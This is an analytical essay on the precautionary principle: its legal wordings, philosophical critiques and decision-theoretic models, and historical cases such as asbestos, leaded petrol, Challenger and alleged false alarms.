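When Jonas published his main book in 1979, West Germany already had a milder version of his rule in its environmental law. Officials called it *Vorsorge*, which means taking care beforehand, and it let them act against pollution before anyone had proved exactly what the pollution did. They were concerned with dangers such as acid rain and a dirty North Sea rather than the end of humanity, and unlike Jonas they were willing to weigh the cost.

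The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* traces the principle to West German clean air legislation of 1970, while Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, dates it to the mid-1970s. Both dates are defensible, because the government drafted a clean air law in 1970 and parliament passed it in 1974. Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969 was slightly earlier, and it allowed the authorities to restrict or ban an activity because of a mere risk, as long as the risk was not too remote.

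### What the texts require

Governments have since put versions of the principle into at least 14 international documents, and scholars have counted at least 19 definitions. The differences between these definitions have practical effects. Suppose a new pesticide is turning up in a river and fish are dying, but nobody has shown that the pesticide is killing them.

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, they may not postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage just because they lack full scientific certainty. They can still decline to act for other reasons, for example that a ban would cost too much or that the loss of some fish is not serious enough.

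The Paris Convention of the same year, which protects the north-east Atlantic, is stricter. If the river carries the pesticide into that sea, the countries that signed must take preventive measures once they have reasonable grounds for concern, even without conclusive evidence. Neither text puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation, brought 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists to the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The Wingspread Statement, which they signed and SEHN has published, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. A pesticide company, for example, would have to show that its product was not killing fish. The threat does not have to be serious or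 irreversible, and the statement does not mention cost.

The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, has an older and even stricter wording. Under it, activities should not proceed if their potential adverse effects "are not fully understood". Read literally, this would ban all pesticides, because nobody fully understands the effects of any of them.

| Text | When it applies | What governments may or must do | Who must provide evidence |
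|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Nobody fully understands the possible harm | Should stop the activity | Developer |
| North Sea declaration, 1987 | The most dangerous substances | May have to act | Not stated |
| North Sea declaration, 1990 | Toxic, persistent substances that build up in living things | Promise to act | Not stated |
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | May not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Not stated |
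| Paris Convention, 1992 | Reasonable grounds for concern | Must take preventive measures | Not stated |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, 1994 | Insufficient evidence | May restrict provisionally | The restricting government must look for more |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Should take precautionary measures | Developer |
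| Biosafety Protocol, 2000 | Uncertainty about an imported genetically modified organism | May restrict the import | Not stated |
| European Commission communication, 2000 | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | May act or decide not to | Decided case by case |

The Charter and the Wingspread Statement have the strictest wordings, but they are not binding. Governments that expect to be held to a rule usually choose looser wording, although the countries around the North Sea made theirs stricter over time. In 1987 they agreed only that they might have to act before they had "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. By 1990 they were promising to act even where there was no scientific evidence to prove such a link.

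### The European Commission's version

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made the precautionary principle a basis of European environmental policy but did not define it. The *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explained how the European Commission meant to use it. Scientists first evaluate the danger as fully as they can and report what they do not know. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept. They may ban a product, fund research, warn the public or do nothing.

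Any restriction must be proportional to the level of protection that politicians have chosen. It must also treat comparable cases alike and resemble earlier measures in similar cases. Officials must weigh the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and review the restriction as the science develops. Health counts for more than money in these comparisons, but the Commission warned against aiming for zero risk, which rarely exists.

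The Commission kept the burden of proof flexible. Companies must show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For most other products, consumers and their associations have to show the danger, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. Officials may shift the burden to a producer in a particular case, but not as a general rule.

The Commission also wanted to reassure trading partners who suspected, with some reason, that Europe used precaution to keep out their goods. Sunstein notes that European farmers appealed to precaution against American competitors who grew genetically modified crops. In 1998 the European Community lost a WTO case over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, because its assessment of the risk did not support the ban. The same year the European Court of Justice upheld a ban on exporting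 British beef, which might have spread a fatal brain disease, and held that officials did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent.

Critics cited by the OECD complain that the Commission never specified how much evidence should trigger the principle, or what officials should do when a restriction creates risks of its own. The Commission also assumed that officials could easily reverse a restriction once new evidence arrived, but consumers may go on avoiding a product after the government has cleared it.

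The treaty mentioned the principle only in connection with the environment, but the Commission also applied it to health. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law has since extended it to dangerous technologies in general, and that it could cover the threat AI may pose to humanity.

### Wildavsky's case for getting richer

Wildavsky thought that people became safer mostly by trial and error, but he also argued that wealth helped protect them. In an entry for Econlib, an economics website, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky point out that to prevent harm in advance, a government must know what the harm will be and how likely it is, and have a remedy that does not make things worse. A society that relies on recovering from harm needs less foresight, but it must have money, knowledge and organisation that it can use for any purpose. For example, a hospital built for ordinary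 patients can also treat the victims of an epidemic that nobody predicted.

A rule that slows economic growth may therefore cost lives even if it removes a real danger. The entry quotes Peter Huber's estimate that a 15 percent rise in income does as much for the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker as removing every hazard from his workplace. It also reports that as Americans grew richer, annual deaths fell from about 1,620 per 100,000 people at the start of the twentieth century to 840 in 2003, and infant deaths fell from 140 per 1,000 births to 7.

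These figures do not show that wealth alone improved health. Cities cut deaths from infectious disease by building sewers and treating water. Wealth paid for these projects, but officials had to decide to fund them, often because they wanted to prevent outbreaks. The entry also claims that people in rich countries are healthier "without exception", yet Costa Ricans, with much lower incomes, live at least as long as Americans. The people who get richer may also not be the ones exposed to the danger, as when a factory owner's extra income does little for the health of neighbours who breathe the factory's smoke.

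The Wildavskys are more convincing about how regulators measure small dangers. American regulators used to estimate cancer risk for an imaginary person who spent 70 years outdoors within 200 metres of a factory and was as sensitive as a laboratory animal bred to get cancer. The errors from such assumptions multiply, so if five of them each overstate the risk threefold, the final estimate is 243 times too high. The Commission accepts that combining worst-case assumptions exaggerates the real risk, but it values the assurance that the estimate is not too low.

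Requiring that assurance can do harm if the alternative is also dangerous. Chlorine in tap water forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, which by the entry's estimate kills about 0.01 people per 100,000 each year. In the early 1900s, before American cities chlorinated their water, typhoid killed about 27 per 100,000. Clean water was not the only reason typhoid disappeared, but banning chlorine to prevent cancer would have caused far more deaths than it prevented.

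The entry calls the precautionary principle "a marvelous piece of rhetoric" because the principle supposedly assumes that regulation never harms anyone's health. Its example, a San Francisco ordinance of 2003, is a poor target. The ordinance closely follows the wording of the Rio Declaration, and an official can accept that uncertainty is no excuse for delay and still ask how a ban would affect people's health. The criticism applies better to the Wingspread Statement.

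In March 1979, shortly after Wildavsky published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Four days later, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident had proved him wrong. He wrote that people had come to fear risks in almost every part of life, and that it was unlikely so many dangers had really grown so quickly. He thought people's perceptions better explained the fear.

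Three Mile Island fits his theory fairly well, because little radiation escaped and the industry improved its training of operators. Chernobyl also taught a lesson seven years later, but it did far more harm, some of it to people in other countries.

Wildavsky's case, as Rothenberg (1993) summarises it in *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, relies heavily on competitive markets learning by trial and error. But buyers can punish a dangerous product only if they know that it hurt them. They soon notice when a ladder collapses, but a chemical that causes cancer 30 years later may earn its maker a fortune before anyone suspects it.

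### Sunstein's charge of paralysis

Wildavsky thought precaution usually led to the wrong choice, while Sunstein thinks its strong form offers no guidance at all. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he distinguishes a weak form like Rio's from a strong one like Wingspread's, which reverses the burden of proof and covers even harm that is neither serious nor irreversible. He mostly accepts the weak form, since people buy smoke alarms and insurance, and governments reasonably spend large sums to prevent unlikely terrorist attacks.

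The strong form of the principle forbids every option, because every option carries some risk. Suppose a government is deciding whether to license a nuclear power station. The station might leak radiation, so the principle forbids it. But if the government refuses the licence, the country may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people, so the principle also forbids refusal. It forbids any compromise, such as a smaller station, as well.

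Sunstein argues that so many people think the principle tells them what to do because they notice only some of the risks. People mind losing what they have more than they mind missing an equal gain, so the side effects of a new drug trouble them more than the cures they would forgo without it. Many also assume that nature is benign and that danger comes mostly from human interference. They worry more about plane crashes than about heat waves because crashes are easier to call to mind. If an outcome is frightening enough, they may ignore how unlikely it is. They also tend to look at one problem at a time and overlook a regulation's effects elsewhere.

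These habits are real, but they do not always favour caution. People find it hard to picture a disaster that has never happened, so they may take a new danger less seriously than they should. Someone can also reach a sensible conclusion for a bad reason, so Sunstein's psychological account does not show which restrictions were mistakes.

Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, disputes the charge that precaution leads to paralysis. He argues that precaution applies equally to every option, including doing nothing, and works best as a way of comparing them. The Wingspread Statement partly supports him, since it calls for examining the full range of alternatives. He says precaution is about "steering innovation, not blocking it", and that doubts about one pesticide help farmers and companies choose a better method of pest control.

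Read this way, the principle no longer forbids everything, but it no longer determines which option to choose. Stirling accepts this and says that other legal principles also need detailed methods to put them into practice. He and Sunstein are closer than they sound, because both want regulators to look at all the risks, but they disagree about whether regulators can quantify those risks reliably. Stirling points out that equally respected studies of energy and chemicals reach very different results depending on their assumptions, and that established industries are well placed to get their assumptions adopted.

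Sunstein later proposed his own repair in *Laws of Fear* (2005). According to a review in *America*, a Jesuit magazine, he would limit precaution to potential catastrophes and use cost-benefit analysis to correct exaggerated fears about other risks. The reviewer welcomed the emphasis on costs and benefits but thought Sunstein was too ready to let planners overrule a public he considered irrational.

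### Steel's consistency test

The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a more direct answer to Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He treats the principle as a rule whose users decide how serious a harm must be, how much evidence they need, and what precaution to take. They must then apply the same standards of harm and evidence to the precaution itself.

For example, suppose a town wants to ban chlorine in its drinking water because any scientifically plausible risk of fatal disease justifies action. Untreated water carries such a risk too, so the same rule also forbids the ban, which therefore fails the test of consistency. The town could instead keep using chlorine but first filter out the plant matter that reacts with it to form chloroform. This would reduce the chloroform, and the chlorine would still kill the germs. Steel adds a test of efficiency, under which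 the town should prefer whichever consistent precaution costs least.

He calls the combination of the two tests proportionality. The Commission uses the same words differently, asking whether a measure suits the chosen level of protection and resembles earlier measures. A ban on chlorine might pass both of the Commission's tests if the town had already banned other carcinogens.

Steel's tests refute the claim that precaution must contradict itself, but they help less when people disagree about the standards. If any plausible risk of death is enough to reject a technology, both the nuclear station and the coal plant fail. If the rule covers only harm that is certain in normal operation, the coal plant fails and the nuclear station probably passes. Someone still has to choose between these rules, and may choose the one that gives the answer they wanted.

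### Gardiner's conditions for assuming the worst

Maximin is a rule for choosing when nobody knows the odds. People who follow it pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is absurd. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago, but would have to fly to Chicago for the better job. Under maximin he should stay in New York, because the plane might crash.

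In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner rescues maximin by restricting it. He takes three conditions from John Rawls and adds a fourth:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain above the worst outcome of the safe option.
3. The other options could have outcomes that they can hardly accept.
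4. The outcomes they consider are realistic ones.

The traveller knows that planes rarely crash and cares a great deal about the better job, so he may fly. The drug in the invented case also fails the second condition. Maximin would keep it off the market because 200,000 deaths are worse than 20,000, but saving 20,000 lives is a substantial gain. A dye that makes sweets slightly brighter and might cause widespread infertility could meet all four conditions, and few people would object to banning it.

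Gardiner's version gives sensible answers but applies to few cases, because the technologies people argue about most offer large benefits as well as large risks. His fourth condition also reintroduces probability. Without it, a regulator could ban the dye because it might attract hostile aliens. To exclude the aliens, she must judge that they are too unlikely, which requires some knowledge of the odds.

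### Repeated chances of ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, and four co-authors defended a strict principle in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), also for a limited class of cases. They are concerned with ruin, meaning harm from which nobody recovers. If each exposure carries an independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Someone who takes a 0.1 percent risk 1,000 times has about a 37 percent chance of surviving, and after 5,000 times the chance is below 1 percent.

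This matters for policy because people tend to judge each risk separately. If 1,000 companies each want to take a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation, each can truthfully call its own contribution small. Bostrom pointed out that nobody can learn from an error that ends civilisation. Taleb and his co-authors therefore reject cost-benefit analysis for ruin but accept it for harm that stays local. They treat a nuclear power station as an ordinary risk and genetically modified crops as a possible source of ruin, because crops can spread and the whole world depends on a few of them.

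The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the danger stays the same each time. If the first trial carries a 0.1 percent risk of ruin, and people learn enough from each trial to halve the risk of the next, the total chance of ruin stays below 0.2 percent however many trials follow. The argument also applies to restraint, because a civilisation that gives up powerful technology still faces a small yearly chance of ruin from an asteroid or a natural plague, and may never develop a defence.

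Genetically modified crops are a doubtful example. Farmers have grown them widely since 1996 without a global disaster. That record does not rule out a small risk, since a disaster with a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year has a 97 percent chance of not happening in 30 years. But the same could be said of almost anything new, including crops bred by older methods. To single out modified crops, Taleb and his co-authors need a convincing account of how a gene in maize could cause global ruin, and they do not really give one.

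One can accept their broader point, that averages mislead when failures can spread, and still use cost-benefit analysis. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that an analyst who accounts for the behaviour of complex systems may find that the costs and benefits favour precaution for AI.

### A threshold for permission

When the probabilities are known, a regulator can calculate how cautious to be. Let *B* be the benefit of permitting a technology if it is harmless, *H* the net loss from permitting it if it is harmful, and *p* the probability that it is harmful. Permission has a positive expected value when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, which means when

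*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the possible loss is 99 times the benefit, the regulator should permit the technology only if the chance of harm is below 1 percent. For the hypothetical drug, *B* is 20,000 lives and *H* is a net 180,000, so the threshold is 10 percent, as before.

A regulator who uses this formula is precautionary without needing a separate principle. She will reject a technology that is 98 percent likely to be harmless if the possible loss is large enough. She requires neither proof of harm nor proof of safety.

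### Waiting for a test

The formula assumes that the regulator must choose now. Signal detection theory adds the option of waiting for more evidence and acting on it. The theory grew out of wartime work on radar, where the problem was to decide how strong a blip had to be before an operator should report an aircraft.

Suppose a safety test produces a score. Harmless technologies score 0 on average and harmful ones score *d*, and in both groups the scores vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1. The larger *d* is, the better the test tells them apart. The regulator does best to restrict any technology that scores above the cutoff

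*x* = *d*/2 + (1/*d*) × [ln(*B*/*H*) + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)]

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. The second lowers the cutoff when the possible loss is large or harm is likely, so that weaker evidence is enough to restrict, and raises it in the opposite case. The results below assume that *H* is again 99 times *B* and that the test is fairly weak, with *d* equal to 1.

| Chance of harm before the test | Cutoff | Best choice |
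|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | −4.1 | Restrict now, because a harmless technology would score low enough to pass only about once in 50,000 tests |
| 1 percent | 0.5 | Wait for the test, which gives the right answer about 69 percent of the time |
| 0.01 percent | 5.1 | Permit now, because a harmful technology would score high enough to fail only about once in 50,000 tests |

At 50 percent, waiting for the test is pointless because the result will almost never change the decision. The regulator should act without waiting for certainty, as the Rio Declaration recommends. At 0.01 percent, she has equally good reason to grant permission without delay. European industry groups have promoted an "innovation principle" since 2013, and this is the best case for its mild reading, that regulators should count lost innovation as a harm. The OECD discusses the principle as a counterweight to the "paralysing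 effect" that critics see in precaution. Between these extremes, the regulator should wait and monitor.

The better a test is, the more often it is worth waiting for the result. If the test is worthless, or nobody trusts the people who run it, there is no reason to wait. Two people with slightly different estimates of a technology's harms and benefits may then disagree completely, with one demanding an immediate ban and the other immediate permission. This may partly explain why arguments about technology become so polarised when people lose trust in scientists.

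Waiting also has a drawback that the table leaves out, because the regulator must decide whether people may use the technology in the meantime. One compromise is a limited trial, such as a "regulatory sandbox", in which a company tries out a product on a few customers for a limited time while a regulator watches, so any harm should stay small. This works well for a banking app but would not work for an organism that spreads by itself. It is also poorly suited to a general-purpose AI model, because nobody can list in advance all the ways people will use it.

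### When nobody knows the probability

A regulator can use the 1 percent threshold without an exact value for *p*. She can permit the technology if every competent expert puts the chance of harm between 0.001 and 0.1 percent, and refuse it if they all put the chance between 5 and 50 percent.

The arithmetic fails when the estimates lie on both sides of the threshold. Suppose one respected group estimates 0.1 percent and another 10 percent. An ordinary average gives about 5 percent, which means refusal. A geometric average, the usual choice for numbers that differ by large factors, gives exactly 1 percent, which is the threshold itself and leaves the regulator without an answer. The regulator would be making the decision by choosing a kind of average, with no better reason to use one than the other. With a truly new technology, the experts may have no past cases to count, so their estimates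 may reflect little more than their temperaments.

She may have the same difficulty with *H*. Some people will not put a finite value on the loss of a species, or of humanity. If *H* is infinite, the threshold falls to zero and she must refuse every technology that has any chance of causing the loss. But if refusing also has some chance of leading to the loss, she must not refuse either, and she is back in the paralysis Sunstein described.

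Gardiner's conditions will settle the cases where the benefit is modest and the danger realistic. In others it may be sensible to fund research that would narrow the estimates before deciding, but that takes time, and the technology will keep developing in the meantime.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

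The effects of a technology can take a very long time to become clear. The OECD gives the example of people who warned that the first railways would be disastrous for health and safety. A century later they looked foolish. Their specific predictions were wrong, but after two centuries their general warning about unpredictable consequences looks better, because burning the coal and oil that powered the transport revolution has warmed the climate.

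Each side relies on half of the dilemma. Cautious people conclude that governments should act early, while they still can. People who favour going ahead reply that early rules are guesses, and that a bad guess can itself become hard to change once an industry has adapted to it.

Collingridge did not think that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he wanted decision-makers to assume that they would be wrong about something and to prefer options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. This resembles Wildavsky's faith in trial and error, but it leads to a different policy. Wildavsky mostly trusted markets to correct mistakes, whereas Collingridge thought that some technologies are hard to correct, especially large ones that take many years to build, and that people should count this against them from the start. His advice would favour many small power stations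 over a few huge ones, even if nobody could yet name a particular danger in the huge ones.

The advice is hard to follow when the less flexible option is also the better one. A city that refuses to build an underground railway because the tunnels could never be moved will still have traffic jams. A technology that looks easy to withdraw may also become difficult to remove after a few years of success.

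American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923. At a government conference two years later, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that the public would not notice until nearly everyone was using the fuel in cars that could run on nothing else. The industry replied that nobody had proved any danger to the public. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

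## What studies of past technologies found

Writers who favour caution often cite leaded petrol because Henderson turned out to be right about it. Their opponents cite cases such as governments' closure of nuclear reactors, which led utilities to burn more coal. A single case proves little, so researchers on both sides have collected many, or have tried to count the deaths that one decision caused.

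The best-known collection on the cautious side is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). It contains 14 case studies of hazards, and a second volume in 2013 added 20 more. The agency asked the specialists who wrote the first volume to establish when the earliest warnings came, how people had used or ignored them, and what costs and benefits followed.

### A century of asbestos

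Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that does not burn. In 1898 the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that its dust was injuring workers, and a government doctor who examined the dust under a microscope saw sharp, glass-like particles. Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos* that in 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient with damaged lungs who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about the patient in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to keep the dust down. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

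In 1930 two government inspectors published the first health study of asbestos workers. A quarter of the 363 people they examined had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as did 66 percent of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. The true rates were probably higher, because the inspectors did not examine workers who had already left through illness. New rules in 1931 required factories to control the dust, but they did not protect people who used asbestos products, such as insulation fitters. The authorities brought only two prosecutions under the rules before 1969.

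Evidence of cancer came next. Turner Brothers, a large manufacturer, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers, and he found that those exposed to asbestos for 20 years or more had ten times the normal rate of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but he published it in 1955. Five years later, researchers in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a very rare cancer, and traced all but two to asbestos. Some of the victims had merely played on waste heaps as children. In 1998, Britain decided to ban asbestos completely.

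Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years. They also cite a Dutch study, which found that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of the country's expected 52,600 victims. Greenpeace commissioned the study, so it is worth checking. Asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain in the mid-1990s. At the same rate per person, the smaller Dutch population would have about 50,000 deaths over the study's 60 or so years, which is close to the expected total of 52,600.

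Asbestos also saved lives. In 1919 a supporter claimed that it could have saved 95 percent of the 2,216 people who died in theatre fires around the world in the 1870s and 1880s. Even if he was right, that would have been only about 100 people a year. Asbestos went into boilers and brakes too, and *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that it could save more lives than it endangered. But some American oil refineries were already using mineral wool for insulation instead in the 1940s.

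Two mistakes helped the asbestos industry keep reassuring people. The diseases take ten to forty years to appear, and factories were gradually getting less dusty, so managers could always blame current cases on past conditions. It would take another few decades to test their claim that the new conditions were safe. Workers also took comfort from the healthy retired colleagues at the annual pensioners' party, but those who had died of the diseases were absent. Gee and Greenberg call this the "pensioners' party fallacy".

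The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* pairs Deane's warning with the ban that followed exactly a century later. This makes the delay look worse than it was, because her evidence justified better ventilation and a count of deaths among asbestos workers, but not a ban. These measures would have been cheap and would probably have revealed the danger decades earlier.

### Leaded petrol and the missing research

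The makers of leaded petrol had a warning before they sold any. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards*, gives the history. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. When the head of the service asked the chairman of General Motors about this, Thomas Midgley, the company's chemist, replied that the company had given the question very serious consideration, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

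General Motors then paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to test the additive on animals. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, had the right to approve drafts of the results, and the bureau agreed to write "ethyl" instead of "lead". In October 1924 workers at a plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five of them died within a week. The day after the fifth death, the bureau announced that the public was in no danger.

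After the conference of 1925, at which Henderson spoke, a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, but said that longer exposure might produce recognisable lead poisoning and that the research must continue. The finding was reasonable for such a short study, but almost nobody outside the industry continued the research until the 1960s. As in the invented drug case, a company had little reason to look for harm when it could sell its product until someone else proved it harmful.

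Alcohol was an alternative to lead. In 1921 Midgley drove a car on a mixture containing 30 percent alcohol and praised how cleanly it burned. Alcohol was more expensive and probably less profitable. By 1925 the company was telling the public that only lead would do the job.

American regulators began to cut the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that clean a car's exhaust. The Oxford Lead Symposium reports that the regulators also cited health, and that the industry fought the rules as far as the Supreme Court and lost. According to *Lead in petrol* (1990), the average amount of lead in Americans' blood then fell closely in step with the amount in petrol. This is good evidence that petrol had been a major source of that lead.

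Lead harms children's brains at doses that cause no obvious illness, so most of the people it harmed never knew. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead, much of it from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 each. They had to estimate blood lead levels for people who had never been tested, then use other studies to convert those levels into lost IQ points. The total could therefore be well off, though even half of it would be an enormous loss.

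### Feynman on the space shuttle

Organisations can be as overconfident about dangers to their own people as Midgley was about a danger to strangers. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber seals, called O-rings, had stiffened in the cold.

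The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident and wrote an appendix to its report about the shuttle's reliability. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight as high as about 1 in 100, while managers at NASA, the American space agency, put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' lowest figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

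Feynman compared these numbers with experience. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Allowing for better technology and careful inspection, he thought a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be achievable. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate of the risk was slightly too low, and the managers' was too low by a factor of more than 1,000.

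NASA also had warnings. Gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights, and on one it burned into a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when someone cut it three times as deep, so managers claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to burn at all, so any burning showed that something was wrong. Each shuttle that came home with damaged seals made the damage seem more acceptable, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that most managers had followed the rules, so replacing them with more honest managers would not have solved the problem.

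On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged them, and the company's own managers overruled them. One of those managers, Robert Lund, later testified that they felt they had to prove the rocket was not ready, when NASA normally made them prove that it was. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to wait, who had a few hours and incomplete data.

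### Perrow's normal accidents

Better managers might have saved *Challenger*, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems even excellent managers could not prevent accidents forever. He developed the theory after the accident at Three Mile Island.

At Three Mile Island, a pump stopped, and a valve that opened to relieve the pressure stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut the supply, but it was losing water. None of the faults was serious alone, and nobody had foreseen the combination.

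Perrow argued that such accidents happen in systems with two properties. Their parts interact in complex ways, so small faults combine unexpectedly, and the parts are tightly coupled, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can be dealt with later. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station has both properties, so Perrow thought serious accidents there were "normal", meaning built into the system, though not frequent. Adding safety devices may not help much because each one adds new interactions. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but keep chemical plants and aircraft and make them safer.

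*Challenger* was not a normal accident in this sense, as Perrow himself said. A single part failed, and the engineers who understood it had warned of the danger.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed with Perrow's pessimism. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, report their own mistakes, and in an emergency defer to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. The carriers seemed to combine strict central control with freedom for the people on the spot. Perrow had argued that complex, tightly coupled systems need both but that no organisation can provide them together.

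But the Berkeley group had picked organisations with good records, some of which may have been lucky. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried a harder test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). American nuclear weapons had never exploded by accident, so he expected their history to support the Berkeley group. Instead he found a series of narrow escapes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence of a military base, and raised the alarm. The wrong bell rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons because they thought war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

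Sagan sided mostly with Perrow, though the Berkeley group could fairly reply that the officer did stop the planes. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute. It does not say how often accidents should happen, so a plant that has not had one yet doesn't disprove it. Flying is a difficult case for the theory, because Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet the risk of dying on a commercial flight has fallen by more than 90 percent since the 1970s. Airlines had thousands of minor failures to learn from, an advantage that the designers of a one-of-a-kind system lack.

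### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner examined the opposite complaint, that regulators are alarmed by dangers that do not exist. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to compile a list of 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. For each case they looked first for a review by an international scientific body, then for one by a national body, and finally for journal articles. Only four of the 88 cases met their definition of a false alarm.

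| Verdict | Cases | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | The hazard exists and people or nature are exposed to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People worried, but no regulator acted | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Critics considered one danger and left out others | Nuclear power |
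| Risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk creates another | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | A regulator acted against a risk that was not there | Saccharin |

Two of the four false alarms concerned food safety. In 1977 American officials required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not apply to people. For more than a decade from the late 1960s, officials also approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food. The other two false alarms concerned outbreaks of disease. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to be as bad as the year before. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Officials stopped after 40 million people had been vaccinated,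 because some had developed a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths.

Only two of the four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner found were restrictions on a safe technology. Neither the maize case nor the vaccine case involved holding a technology back. The vaccine case was closer to the reverse, since a government rushed out a new product for fear of something worse.

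They reached such a low number partly because of how they defined a real risk. They counted a case as one if the hazard and the exposure both existed, whether or not the regulation was worth its cost. They included the pesticide DDT, but critics mainly complain that restricting it let malaria spread, which they can believe while accepting that DDT harms birds. They also included the 1998 contamination of Sydney's water, although later investigation suggested that the laboratory had greatly overstated the number of parasites, and doctors found no rise in illness.

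A false alarm can also do harm when no regulator acts on it. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, the scare over the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine did "incalculable damage" to public confidence in vaccination and to children who went unprotected. Hansen and Tickner exclude this scare, so anyone using their work to assess the harm done by unfounded fear will need to add such cases.

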